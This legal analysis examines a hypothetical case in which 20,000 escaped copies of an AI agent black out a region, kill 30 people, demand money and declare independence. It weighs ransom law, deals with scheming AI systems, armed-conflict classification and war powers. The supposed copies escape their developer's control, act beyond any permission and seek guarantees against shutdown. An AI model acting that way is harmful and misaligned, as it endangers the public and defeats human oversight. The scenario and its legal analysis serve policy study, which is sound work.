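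A hospital that paid the copies to keep its scheduling network running would probably not violate US sanctions, unless the money went to a person or exchange on the Treasury's sanctions list. The copies are not on that list, and federal law generally allows ransom payments to recipients who are not under sanctions. The Treasury advised companies in 2021 that a ransomware payment may violate sanctions if the recipient is listed. It can impose civil penalties even if the payer did not know who the recipient was, and its default is to refuse requests for permission to pay. It treats a prompt report to the police as a significant mitigating factor.

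Some governments have stricter rules for public bodies. A 2021 North Carolina law forbids state agencies and local governments to pay an attacker who has encrypted their data and demands money to unlock it, or even to discuss the demand with the attacker. Britain's government said in July 2025 that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. The copies in version 1 have not encrypted anything, so the North Carolina law would not stop a public hospital there from answering them. The law would apply to software that had locked the hospital's records and demanded money, if a court was willing to call the software an "entity".

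### What an official may promise

Even an official who may lawfully talk to the copies can offer only what the law allows the government to give. In the United States, no official can spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that the official lacks authority. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy worker lost six months of disability payments because he relied on wrong advice from a government employee. The Supreme Court held that the mistake could not entitle him to money that the statute denied him.

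A President could therefore promise the copies a delay in enforcement, but could not on his own give them $10 million, the right to own property or a permanent guarantee against shutdown. The money would need an appropriation, and the other two would need legislation. He could offer a pardon for federal crimes, but a pardon would be no use to software that cannot commit a crime. He also could not easily settle the claims of the 30 victims' families. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let President Carter's hostage agreement with Iran end Americans' lawsuits against that country, but the Court relied on a long history of Congress accepting such settlements with foreign states.

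Parliamentary governments have the same problem in a milder form. A British minister usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so can expect to get the necessary law passed. But the minister cannot bind a future Parliament, which can repeal that law.

### Who could bind 20,000 copies

An agreement is of little use if the agents that make it cannot commit the others to it. In 1739, Cudjoe signed a treaty with Britain that covered only the western Maroons, so Britain had to make a separate treaty later that year with Quao, a leader in the east.

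The Treaty of New Echota is a worse example. A government that wants a particular deal has an incentive to find somebody willing to sign it, and in 1835 the United States made a treaty with a small group of Cherokee who agreed to give up the nation's land in the East without the Cherokee government's authorization. Principal Chief John Ross sent Congress a protest with thousands of signatures. The Senate approved the treaty anyway, with no votes to spare, and in 1838 the army began forcing the Cherokee west. About 4,000 are thought to have died.

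Under agency law, the answer normally depends on what authority the group gave its representative. But the copies are not legal persons, so none of them can legally appoint another. A would need practical evidence that the rest would comply. If it asked a random sample of 300 copies and all of them accepted the terms, A could be 95% confident that no more than about 200 of the 20,000 disagreed. That might be enough for a promise to keep a network running, which needs most copies to cooperate, but it would be poor protection against another blackout, which a handful of copies might be able to cause. If only one copy disagreed, A would have to ask 19,000 copies to have a 95% chance of finding it.

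Sampling also assumes that the copies answer honestly and will later behave as they said they would. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal for bargaining with AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, points out that a model which accepts a deal in one conversation may know nothing about it in the next. Its preferred remedy is to train the model on documents about the deal. That could work for a developer that still controls the weights, but A could not retrain copies that had escaped. A could instead ask them to store the terms in a shared file that every copy reads when it starts.

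People also disagree about which entity is making the promise. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) leaves open whether the relevant individual is the model's weights, one running instance or a larger system of many instances. If it is the weights, one promise might cover all 20,000 copies and any made later, but if it is the instance, A would need a promise from each one, including any new copies. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a model may act on different goals when given different prompts, but argues that simple deals could still work if offering them reliably improves its behaviour.

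A cautious government would ask for concessions that do not depend on every copy keeping its word. The copies could give the hospitals the scheduling software, or transfer some of their cryptocurrency to an account that requires a human trustee's key as well as theirs. A can check either immediately. The transfer would not settle who owns the money, so the developer or the victims' families could still claim it.

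### Promises to something that is not a legal person

A contract needs at least two legal persons. If A promised the copies that it would leave their servers running, and then broke the promise, they could not sue. If the copies broke a promise, A could not sue them either, and would have to seize their money or switch them off. A court might find that the contract was with the developer, since American law allows software to make contracts for the people who use it. But that would be hard to argue here, because the copies had announced that they no longer acted for the developer.

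Trust law already makes some promises about non-persons enforceable. In most American states, an owner can leave money in trust for the care of a pet, and a court can let a human enforce the trust on the animal's behalf. The Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted in some form, also allows trusts without a beneficiary for other lawful purposes, for up to 21 years. A developer could plausibly set up such a trust to keep the copies' weights in storage, with a charity empowered to sue if the trustee deleted them. This is an inference, since no court is known to have considered a trust for an AI system. English law generally does not enforce private trusts for a purpose, with a few exceptions that include pets.

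Several proposals since 2025 use a similar structure. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of AI systems that make deals with a developer. The developer would donate money to the foundation for a particular system, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could check whether the system had kept its side of the deal. The system would then have to rely more on the foundation than on the developer. Redwood Research concedes that it might be hard to bind the trustees legally, so its plan also relies on choosing trustees who care about the job.

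*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes an arrangement that relies less on the courts to protect AI systems. The developer would sign ordinary contracts with people the AI system trusts. Each person would publicly recommend that AI systems work for the developer, and the developer would pay that person if the systems behaved as agreed. The person would separately promise the AI system to spend the money as the system wished. A court could enforce the contract but not the promise, so the system would spread its risk among several people, preferably in different countries.

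Stephen Fowler, a reader of Nardo's proposal, warned that it would make blackmail easier and encourage researchers to negotiate on their own. He also suspected that it would be "totally unpalatable to any major government". Another reader, Mikhail Samin, doubted that an AI system could tell whether the contract was real, since the developer might have faked everything the system could see. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem, but thought it would be smaller for systems that move freely around the internet. The copies in the test case would move freely too, so they could look up a statute or court record in many sources, though A might still deceive them by controlling their connections.

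A government would also have to overcome its own record of deception. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* and related proposals acknowledge that developers routinely lie to models in safety tests, and American police may lawfully lie to suspects during questioning. Under Forethought's draft policy, a company would reserve special tags for statements it promises are true. It would remove the tags from customers' messages, log every authorized use and have an officer check the log each quarter. It would also keep the weights of deployed models so that it could later compensate the models for harm.

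Forethought notes that no law prevents people from defrauding AI systems, so a company could abandon such a policy without being legally accountable to the system it had misled. A legislature could go further and make it an offence for an official to issue a false statement through a designated channel. Prosecutors could then enforce the rule without the copies being legal persons, but the copies would have to trust prosecutors who work for the government that made the promise.

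Most of these schemes are for developers bargaining with models they still control. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that a developer may lack the authority to give an AI system what it wants, and its author would welcome governments taking over the human side of the bargaining if they took the risk seriously. The copies already have $50 million, so they might care more about a guarantee against shutdown than about payment. A developer cannot promise how the police will behave. A minister can, but only within the law and only for as long as the minister's successors agree.

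## Whether artificial agents can be a party to an armed conflict

If talks with the copies failed, or if the copies attacked first as in version 2 of the test case, A's lawyers would have to decide whether A was in an armed conflict. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight, even if they expect some civilians to die too. Outside one, police may generally kill only to protect life.

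### Armed conflict as a question of fact

Before 1949, a state could try to avoid the laws of war by denying that its fighting was a war. The Geneva Conventions made this harder by using the term "armed conflict". A Red Cross commentary of 1952 explained that a state can always pretend to be carrying out a police action. In *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross applies the term according to the facts of the fighting.

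No international authority decides which situations qualify as armed conflicts. The parties classify their own fighting, and the ICRC makes a separate assessment, which it usually shares with them. In 2024 it counted more than 120 armed conflicts, about 100 of them non-international. It ignores the parties' motives and whether one side considers the other illegitimate. The existence of an armed conflict would therefore not depend on A insisting that the copies were stolen software, or on the copies calling their announcement a declaration of war.

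An international armed conflict needs states, or bodies such as the United Nations, on both sides. Since the copies are not a state, any armed conflict between them and A would be non-international unless it counted as a war of national liberation. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a people fighting colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime can bring the full law of international conflict into force by sending a declaration to the Swiss government, as the Polisario Front did for Western Sahara in 2015. The copies could send such a declaration, but they would have to be a people to qualify, and running on a rented server does not amount to living under colonial rule.

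Version 3 could involve two conflicts at once. If A bombed data centres in B without B's consent, the ICRC would classify this as an international armed conflict between A and B, even if A was aiming only at the copies, though some lawyers disagree. A might also be in a non-international conflict with the copies. If B had financed or equipped the copies and helped to plan their attacks, they would count as B's own force, so it would not matter whether they were a party themselves. B's refusal to act against them is far from enough to make them B's force.

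### Recognition of belligerency

Until 1949 the laws of war did not automatically cover a government's fight with rebels. They applied if the government recognized the rebels as belligerents, either expressly or by itself using the rights of a belligerent. After President Lincoln announced a blockade of Confederate ports in April 1861, Britain declared its neutrality, which implied a war with two sides.

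Recognition of belligerency also gave foreign states duties. Britain had to keep both sides from fitting out warships in its ports. It failed to stop the *Alabama* and other Confederate raiders, and in 1872 arbitrators ordered it to pay the United States $15.5 million. Governments wanted evidence of real power before they granted the status. In 1875 President Grant refused it to rebels in Cuba, who in his view had no working government with a fixed seat and held no port.

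The copies hold no territory, so they would fail Grant's test too. A could probably still recognize them as belligerents. In version 3, it might be tempted to do so in order to accuse B of breaching a neutral's duties, as the United States accused Britain. But A would gain little from recognition, because every state already has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Recognition would also support the copies' claim of independence. Governments have rarely recognized belligerency since the Geneva Conventions made the basic rules apply without it.

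### The two tests for a non-international conflict

The Geneva Conventions do not define armed conflict. Courts now use the definition from *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1995), a case before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal said that a non-international conflict exists when a government and an organized armed group, or two such groups, engage in "protracted armed violence". Later judgments took this to require that the violence be intense enough and that each non-state side be organized enough. The tribunal used these two tests to exclude banditry, short-lived and unorganized insurrections, and terrorism.

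In *Prosecutor v. Boškoski and Tarčulovski* (2008), on the fighting in Macedonia in 2001, the tribunal grouped the signs of organization under five headings: a command structure, the capacity to carry out organized operations, logistics, discipline, and the ability to speak with one voice. The ICRC lists similar signs and adds a headquarters and control of territory, but no single sign is essential.

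These tests come from cases about people fighting with conventional weapons. The main study of how they apply online is *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote under the direction of the American lawyer Michael Schmitt. The NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn sponsored the manual, but its rules are the experts' opinion and do not bind states.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a group could be organized even if its members never met in person. They had in mind a group with leaders who assign targets, share attack tools and check whether an attack has worked. They did not think that hackers become a group just by attacking the same state at the same time, even if they take their tools and targets from the same website. Buchan's *Cyber Warfare and the Status of Anonymous under International Humanitarian Law* examines the borderline case of Anonymous,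 a loose collective of like-minded hackers that attacked Israeli sites during Israel's 2014 conflict with Hamas. A collective with no leaders and no division of labour would not count as organized under the majority's test.

### Whether the copies are organized

Command is the hardest of the *Boškoski* factors to judge in version 2. A tribunal would look for somebody who gives orders and others who carry them out. But 20,000 copies of one model might all attack on the same night without orders, because the same weights produced the same response to the same news. By the Tallinn majority's reasoning, the copies would not be organized, however disciplined they looked from outside, because they would be acting in parallel without coordinating.

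The ICRC reasons similarly about coalitions of armed groups. It would add together the violence of several groups only if they coordinated, for example by dividing tasks or running joint operations, and it says a shared ideology or common enemy is not enough. Identical weights are arguably just a very exact form of shared ideology. A would therefore need evidence of coordination, such as messages in which some copies assigned targets to others.

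The copies' capacity to carry out operations is easier to show. They cut the power to a whole region, which probably took reconnaissance, planning and timing. It is less clear that they could sustain such operations, because their servers are inside A and the police could disconnect them within hours of finding them.

The copies would do well on logistics. Rebel armies have to find, train and feed recruits, while the copies can rent another server and start another trained copy in minutes, as long as the $50 million lasts. Radin (2016) asked whether an armed group's reliance on autonomous weapons could affect when a conflict crosses the legal threshold. The question is difficult partly because courts treat recruitment and training as signs of organization, and a force of machines may need neither.

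A party to an armed conflict must have enough discipline to make its members obey the law of armed conflict. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether this requirement disqualifies online groups, whose leaders have no physical contact with their members. Copies of an artificial agent might enforce the law among themselves more easily than human hackers do if some copies controlled the shared money and could stop paying for a disobedient copy's server. But Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions also requires each party to collect and care for the wounded, and the copies could do little of this without human help.

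The announcement and the offer to the hospitals suggest that the copies can speak with one voice. But a few copies could have sent both, and only the behaviour of the rest would show whether they accepted those few as spokesmen. If investigators found a working chain of command, the copies would probably meet the organization test in every respect except that they are not people.

### Whether one blackout is intense enough

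Tribunals judge intensity by the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties, the damage and how many civilians have fled. Attacks count even if the other side doesn't fight back, but the ICRC considers it "extremely unlikely" that a single use of force would be intense enough.

Even brief violence can qualify as an armed conflict. In January 1989, 42 people attacked an army barracks at La Tablada in Argentina and fought soldiers for about 30 hours. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held in *Abella v. Argentina* (1997) that this was an armed conflict, because the attackers had planned and carried out a military operation against the armed forces and the army had fought back. The blackout in version 2 involved no battle, though it may have killed about as many people as the one at La Tablada.

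Most governments that have published a view accept that cyber operations alone could start a non-international armed conflict, but they expect this to be rare. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Non-international armed conflict* collects their statements. Costa Rica says that a single cyber operation in which a non-state group damages critical infrastructure would not normally be enough. Germany says the same of large-scale intrusions and significant data theft. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have been an armed conflict even if OpenAI's agents had been acting on no one's behalf.

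The threshold is much lower between states. In one of Austria's examples, which is close to version 2, a state attacks another state's power grid, and the collapse foreseeably disrupts medical facilities and kills a significant number of people. Austria says this starts an international armed conflict at once. So if B's intelligence service had caused the same blackout with the same code, A and B would be in an armed conflict from the first day, whereas A probably would not be in one if the copies had acted alone.

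A's response could change the answer. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 13* describes an armed group that opens the floodgates of several dams, killing several people, after which fighting breaks out with the army. According to its analysis, if no foreign state controlled the group, the non-international conflict would begin only when the army responded with force. It cites the Swiss jurist Dietrich Schindler, who considered violence intense enough for such a conflict when it compels a government to use its army because the police cannot cope. Without the requirement that the government be compelled, it could give itself wartime powers just by sending in troops. In version 2 the police can enter the building and cut the power, so nothing compels A to use its army.

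The attack in version 2 is therefore probably not an armed conflict, whatever the copies are. A longer campaign could be one. In *Prosecutor v. Limaj* (2005), the Yugoslav tribunal found that clashes in Kosovo every three to seven days were intense enough. If the copies caused a deadly blackout every week for two months, and armed drones kept the police away from the servers, the intensity test would probably be met and A would have to decide whether machines can be a party to the conflict.

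### Whether a party must have human members

No court is known to have decided whether a group without human members can be a party. One view is that it cannot, because the law of armed conflict is addressed to people. Lewis (2022), in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*, argues that existing international law requires humans to exercise and implement it, and that they may not hand this role to artificial agents. He adds that the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons. Lewis is writing about states and international organizations that use AI, so applying his argument to agents that act for nobody is an inference, though quite a natural one. If a party must decide whether an attack would kill too many civilians, and only a human may lawfully make that decision, a party without humans could never comply.

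Another reason to think Common Article 3 could not bind the copies comes from how it binds rebels, who never signed the Geneva Conventions. One common explanation is that a state that ratifies a treaty makes law for everyone on its territory. That law binds rebels because they are persons, so it does not bind software, which is not a person.

On this view the copies are weapons that have lost their owner, and the law has dealt with such weapons before. A drifting sea mine can sink a ship years after the navy that laid it has ceased to exist, but nobody regards the mine as a party to a conflict. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines puts the duty on the people who use the weapon, prohibiting drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control.

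The opposing view relies on the wording of the tests. *Tadić* requires an organized armed group but does not specify what its members must be made of. The ICRC says that the existence of a non-international conflict depends only on organization and intensity. The law of armed conflict exists to protect victims, and people in a blackout need protection no matter who caused it. A defender of this view could add that a rebel army is a party even though nobody can try or imprison the army itself, although the International Criminal Court can try its commander.

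This functional view is mostly an inference from the tests, with little scholarship behind it. Recent work on AI in war generally assumes that a human or a state is using the system. *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025) notes that no rule of international law expressly addresses the use of AI in war. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* reports the common position that international law is "technologically neutral", meaning that it applies whatever tools people use. Existing rules therefore apply to a state's drones, but this doesn't settle whether a drone could have duties of its own. According to a report on multi-agent systems cited by Blycha and colleagues, legal doctrine traces harm to a principal, and agents without an accountable principal raise the question of legal personhood, which the report leaves open.

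*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) objects to calling autonomous weapons "artificial agents", arguing that only the most advanced machines of science fiction could have agency. It adds that a human clone would be artificial and still a full combatant, with all the rights and responsibilities of one. Being manufactured therefore does not disqualify a machine. The argument leaves open how the law should treat a machine that did have agency.

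The two views differ on the purpose of the organization test. The ICRC says that parties need some organization because they have to make their members comply with the law. A well-coordinated artificial population might do better than many militias if that means complying reliably, but the copies fail if it means answering for violations, because none of them could stand trial. Courts have only considered armed groups whose members could stand trial, so the cases do not show which reading is right. A court today would probably reject the copies as a party and look for a human group behind them. If it found even a small group with a leader and a plan, the people would be the armed group, the copies would be their weapons, and the ordinary tests would apply.

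### Whether a machine can be a civilian

The law of armed conflict divides people into fighters and civilians, and things into military objectives and civilian objects. Grimal and Pollard, in *“Embodied AI” and the Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2020), ask whether the category of civilian should include some machines. Their example is a robot medic that shoots back at a soldier attacking its patient. A human civilian who joins the fighting loses protection from attack while doing so. Grimal and Pollard ask whether a robot can "participate" in that sense, and how an attacker should weigh the harm of destroying it.

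Grimal and Pollard worry that the ICRC's guidance on participation in hostilities would sometimes protect civilian objects better than human combatants. Under the guidance, soldiers who are in doubt are to presume that a person is a civilian. Grimal and Pollard would judge each case on its facts and add a "Turing-like test" to help decide whether a machine is participating.

This gap is narrower than it sounds. Under Additional Protocol I, a civilian object becomes a military objective when its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. A soldier under fire from a robot can therefore already shoot it without deciding whether it is a civilian. The proposal also covers only robots with bodies, so it would not apply to the copies, which are software on other people's machines.

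It is also unclear whether software counts as an object. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an "object" under the rules on attacks because it is intangible. Others disagree, because that would leave civilian records with little protection. If the majority is right, A could delete the copies' weights without attacking any object, as long as the deletion did not damage or disable something else. The servers are clearly objects, and other customers may be using them.

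### What turns on the answer

The classification matters more for the people near the copies than for the copies. Suppose A could stop the next blackout only by bombing a data centre where ten technicians were working. In an armed conflict, the attack could be lawful if ten civilian deaths were not excessive compared with the military advantage and A had taken every feasible precaution. In a police operation, A could almost never justify killing ten innocent people. A government that too readily called a software attack an armed conflict would therefore give itself wider permission to kill bystanders.

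If the copies were a party to an armed conflict, people who help them would also be in greater danger. Suppose a programmer writes the code for the next blackout. If there is no armed conflict, he is a criminal suspect, and the police must try to arrest him. If there is a conflict and the copies are a party to it, A's forces may attack him while he takes a direct part in the hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, as Grimal and Pollard set it out, he does so only if his act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is connected to hostilities between the parties. If machines cannot be a party and no other group is fighting, his act fails the last requirement and he keeps a civilian's protection.

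The requirement of direct causation is hard to apply when a person starts an AI system and the system chooses what to attack. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines this problem in civilian cyber operations carried out through AI. The person's place in an organization also matters. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 18* considers IT workers who share a building, some with uniforms and ranks in the army's cyber unit and others who remain civilians. The status of human helpers in version 3 would be even less certain if A and B were in an international conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War* reports that lawyers disagree on whether members of armed groups count as civilians in such conflicts.

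The rules for human fighters suit software badly, as the case of surrender shows. It is a war crime to kill a fighter who has surrendered or is unconscious. If the copies were fighters, a suspended copy would be as helpless as an unconscious soldier, and A could not lawfully delete it. If they are objects, A has no duty to accept their surrender, though accepting the keys to their money would be sensible. A would also have to treat the weights as the developer's property and might need them as evidence.

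Captured fighters have prisoner-of-war status only in international conflicts. In a non-international conflict, a state may try captured rebels for taking up arms, but it must treat them humanely and give them a fair trial. It is unclear what either duty would mean for a copy of an artificial agent that cannot commit a crime. A state could voluntarily observe both duties by storing each captured copy and letting nobody tamper with it.

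A conflict with copies might also have no clear end. The ICRC considers a non-international conflict over when one party has ceased to exist, or when fighting has stopped for good with no real risk of resuming. One stored set of weights could restart the whole population, so a government could claim that the risk was still real years after the last attack, and keep its wartime powers. However, the ICRC rejects the idea of a global non-international conflict and would extend the law of armed conflict into a neighbouring country only where fighting had spilled over the border. If some copies moved to a third country and did nothing there, A could not treat that country as part of the war zone.

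### Crime, malfunction, disaster and the Emu War

A government can respond forcefully without calling the situation an armed conflict. Three other labels are available, and more than one can apply at once.

| Label | Who mainly responds | What it requires | Main difficulty in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Police and prosecutors | A person who committed an offence | No human directed the attack |
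| Malfunction | The developer, regulators and civil courts | A defective product or a careless company | The developer no longer controls the copies |
| Disaster | Emergency services, sometimes with the army's help | Harm that local services cannot handle | Relief does not stop the next attack |
| Armed conflict | The armed forces | An organized group and intense violence | One attack, and no human members |

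A deadly attack by a well-organized group can remain a crime. In 1995 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sect had a strict hierarchy and its own chemical plant. Soldiers helped decontaminate the trains, but Japan treated the attack as mass murder, and its courts tried the leaders. For version 2, A could combine a criminal investigation with emergency relief. President Bush declared a federal emergency in New York after the blackout of August 2003, which was not an attack.

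A government that wanted the developer to pay would benefit from calling the attack a malfunction, while the developer might prefer to call it an act of war, since many insurance policies exclude war. The label alone would not decide the insurance claim. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court held that the war exclusion in the drug company Merck's policies did not apply to damage from the 2017 NotPetya malware, which the United States blamed on Russia, because the exclusion required military action.

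Australia's "Emu War" of 1932 shows that a government can use soldiers and machine guns in an operation popularly called a war without being at war in law. Wheat farmers in Western Australia asked the defence minister for help against some 20,000 emus that were eating their crops. He sent Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The birds scattered under fire, and the army withdrew after a few days. It soon returned, and when it left for good in December, Meredith claimed 986 kills.

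Nobody declared war in Australia's 1932 "Emu War". The emus could not have been a belligerent under the law of the time, or an organized armed group under current law. The soldiers' authority came from Australian law, and the operation was pest control with military equipment.

Unlike the emus, the copies can plan an attack, make an offer and kill 30 people, so a description of their command structure might be accurate rather than a joke. But the legal point also applies to version 2. If its own law allowed it, A could send soldiers to guard its power stations or help the police enter a data centre without being in an armed conflict with anyone.

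## Who may declare war or authorize force under national constitutions

If A wanted to send soldiers against the copies, its constitution would determine who could give the order. In the United States, Congress has the power to declare war and the President commands the armed forces. International law separately determines whether the force is lawful.

### What a declaration of war switches on

The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* (2014) counts 11 American declarations of war, each against a foreign nation, in five wars between 1812 and 1942. Congress can instead pass an authorization for the use of military force, which lets the President fight without a declared state of war. In 1815 President Madison asked for a declaration of war on Algiers, which was attacking American ships, but Congress gave him only an authorization.

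The difference between declaring war and authorizing force matters mainly because of "standby" statutes, which give the government no extra power until some event triggers them. The Congressional Research Service lists more than 250, some triggered by a declaration of war and others by the existence of a war or a national emergency. A declaration triggers many automatically, while an authorization appears to trigger none. For example, the government may conduct electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war.

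Courts sometimes read "war" in a statute to mean only a declared war. In *United States v. Averette* (1970), the highest military court held that the army could not court-martial a civilian employee in Vietnam, because Congress had never declared war there. Congress amended the court-martial statute in 2006.

A declaration of war on the copies in the test case would do little to the copies themselves and would mostly give the government power over the people and companies around them. Many wartime powers concern an enemy nation's citizens or trade with its territory, and the copies have neither. Powers over American companies would be more useful. For example, a declaration would satisfy the "war" condition for taking over wire communications under the Communications Act.

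It is unclear whether Congress could declare war on artificial agents. The Constitution gives it the power to "declare War" without specifying against whom (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The Declare War Clause, Part 3*, 2024). So far, Congress has declared war only on nations.

### *Bas v. Tingy* and limited war

Congress can also authorize war without declaring it. In the late 1790s French privateers, private warships licensed by their government, were seizing American merchant ships, and Congress let the navy fight armed French vessels at sea. A privateer captured the merchant ship *Eliza* on 31 March 1799, and the American warship *Ganges* recaptured her three weeks later. The *Ganges*'s commander, Tingy, claimed half the value of the ship and cargo under a law on vessels retaken from "the enemy" after more than 96 hours. The *Eliza*'s master, John Bas, replied that France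 was not an enemy without a declared war, so an earlier law applied and Tingy should get only an eighth.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Tingy in *Bas v. Tingy* (1800). Justice Bushrod Washington distinguished "perfect" war, in which one whole nation fights another, from "imperfect" war, which is confined to certain places, persons and things. In an imperfect war, nobody may go beyond what the government has authorized. Justice Samuel Chase wrote that Congress may wage a war "limited in place, in objects, and in time".

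Under the reasoning in *Bas v. Tingy*, Congress could authorize the armed forces only to disable particular data centres for 30 days. But Justice Washington defined public war as a contest by force "between two nations", and nobody doubted that France was one. The case therefore supports Congress's power to authorize a limited war, but not necessarily one against an enemy that isn't a state.

### The Prize Cases and an enemy whose independence is denied

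In April 1861 President Lincoln blockaded the Confederate ports while Congress was out of session. The navy captured several ships, including the *Amy Warwick*, whose captain did not know about the war. A blockade binds neutral ships only in wartime, and the owners argued that Congress had declared no war, so Lincoln was merely suppressing an insurrection and had no right to take their property.

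In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld the Union blockade of Southern ports by five votes to four, according to Teaching American History's *The Prize Cases*. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a war can exist even if the two sides do not acknowledge each other as independent nations. He reasoned that nobody formally declares a civil war, and that it becomes a war through the number, power and organization of the people who fight it. In his account, the conflict is a war when rebels hold territory and have declared independence, cast off their allegiance, organized armies and begun hostilities. He also gave an older test, under which a civil war exists when a revolt prevents the courts from staying open.

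The copies in version 2 would meet few of these tests. They have announced their independence and made an attack, but they hold no territory, have no army, and never owed an allegiance they could cast off. A's courts are open, except perhaps in areas without power.

Grier also held that the President may not start a war, but that if someone else starts one, he must "resist force by force" without waiting for Congress. The courts would accept the President's judgment on whether an insurrection had grown so large that he had to treat the rebels as belligerents. In any case, Congress had approved Lincoln's actions afterwards. ConText's *The Prize Cases (1863), Dissenting Opinion* reprints the dissenters' reply that only the government's war-making power could change the country's legal condition from peace to war. They applied this rule to civil and foreign wars alike.

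The majority still recognized limits on the President's power. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), according to Teaching American History, all five of its members joined a unanimous ruling that he could not have a military tribunal try an American citizen where the civil courts were open. A programmer who helped the copies in version 2 would therefore probably be tried in a civil court.

### "Nations, organizations, or persons"

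Congress has authorized force against enemies that were not states. In 1819 it let the President use the navy against pirates. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed an authorization of force against the "nations, organizations, or persons" that the President determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible.

The Supreme Court has held that the 2001 authorization grants the president some wartime powers. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court allowed the government to detain an American citizen accused of fighting for the Taliban, but held that he was entitled to contest the accusation. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), it held that the authorization did not permit military commissions that broke existing law. Later presidents extended the authorization to groups such as Islamic State by treating them as associates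 or successors of al-Qaeda.

"Organization" fits an artificial population better than "nation" or "person". An artificial population is not a nation, and federal law does not treat software as a person. Copies that share money, divide up tasks and choose a spokesman are organized in the everyday sense, but the federal criminal code defines an organization as "a person other than an individual", and a court might use that definition to conclude that Congress meant a body of people.

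The 2001 authorization would not apply to the copies, because they had nothing to do with September 11. A new authorization would not have to use the words "nations, organizations, or persons". Congress could authorize force against any computer running the model that carried out the attack, and then nobody would need to decide whether the copies were an organization. *Bas v. Tingy* suggests that Congress could also limit where and for how long force may be used.

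### Sudden attacks and the War Powers Resolution

Congress might take days to pass anything after the blackout in version 2. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed giving Congress the power to "declare" rather than "make" war, so that the President could still "repel sudden attacks". Lawyers broadly accept that the President has this power but disagree about how far it extends. He could plausibly order the military to stop the attack while it was under way. The argument for acting without Congress would be weaker a week later if the copies had done nothing more, because he would then be trying to prevent a future attack.

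The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 also makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which grew out of the 1795 and 1807 laws that Grier relied on. One provision lets the President use troops when "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages" or a rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. That would be hard to show in version 2, since the police can enter the building. The President must also first order the insurgents to "retire peaceably to their abodes", an order that software can't follow.

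The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if their safety requires it, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline. The Resolution does not define "hostilities". In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not qualify, partly because American forces faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on suspected drug boats.

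If the military used software to delete the agent's copies, no soldier would be in danger, so on this reading the 60-day period would never begin. Congress could order the operation to stop, but since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) such an order almost certainly needs a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

### The armed conflict with drug cartels

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. About a month later the White House notified Congress that President Trump had "determined" that the country was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, according to MS NOW's *Republicans reject effort to curb Trump’s military strikes in international waters*. The Senate then voted 51 to 48 against taking up a resolution to stop the strikes.

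The main legal criticism is that smuggling is a crime rather than armed violence between organized forces, so there is no armed conflict and the people on the boats are civilians. *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder* (Harrison, 2026) argues that Congress is wrong even to debate the strikes in terms of war powers and war crimes, because the President is ordering summary executions. The Justice Department opinion the administration relies on is still secret.

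The administration did not always call its operations war. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid that officials described as law enforcement that did not need approval from Congress. CBS News' *Senate advances war powers resolution to limit further Trump strikes on Venezuela* reports that the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further force there. The resolution soon failed when the vice president broke a 50–50 tie, and a similar one failed in the House in a 215–215 tie, according to Common Dreams' *House Republicans Defeat Another Venezuela War Powers Resolution by 'Tightest Margin'*.

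The boat strikes have continued. On 2 September, the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026) announced another attempt to end them. Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026) reports that a strike killed six people on 30 November. Truthout's *Trump Admin Kills 6 in Boat Strike* puts the total at 249 dead, based on Pentagon announcements. Seventeen Ecuadorian fishermen have sued over three strikes that the administration has not publicly claimed, but no court is known to have ruled on whether the campaign is legal.

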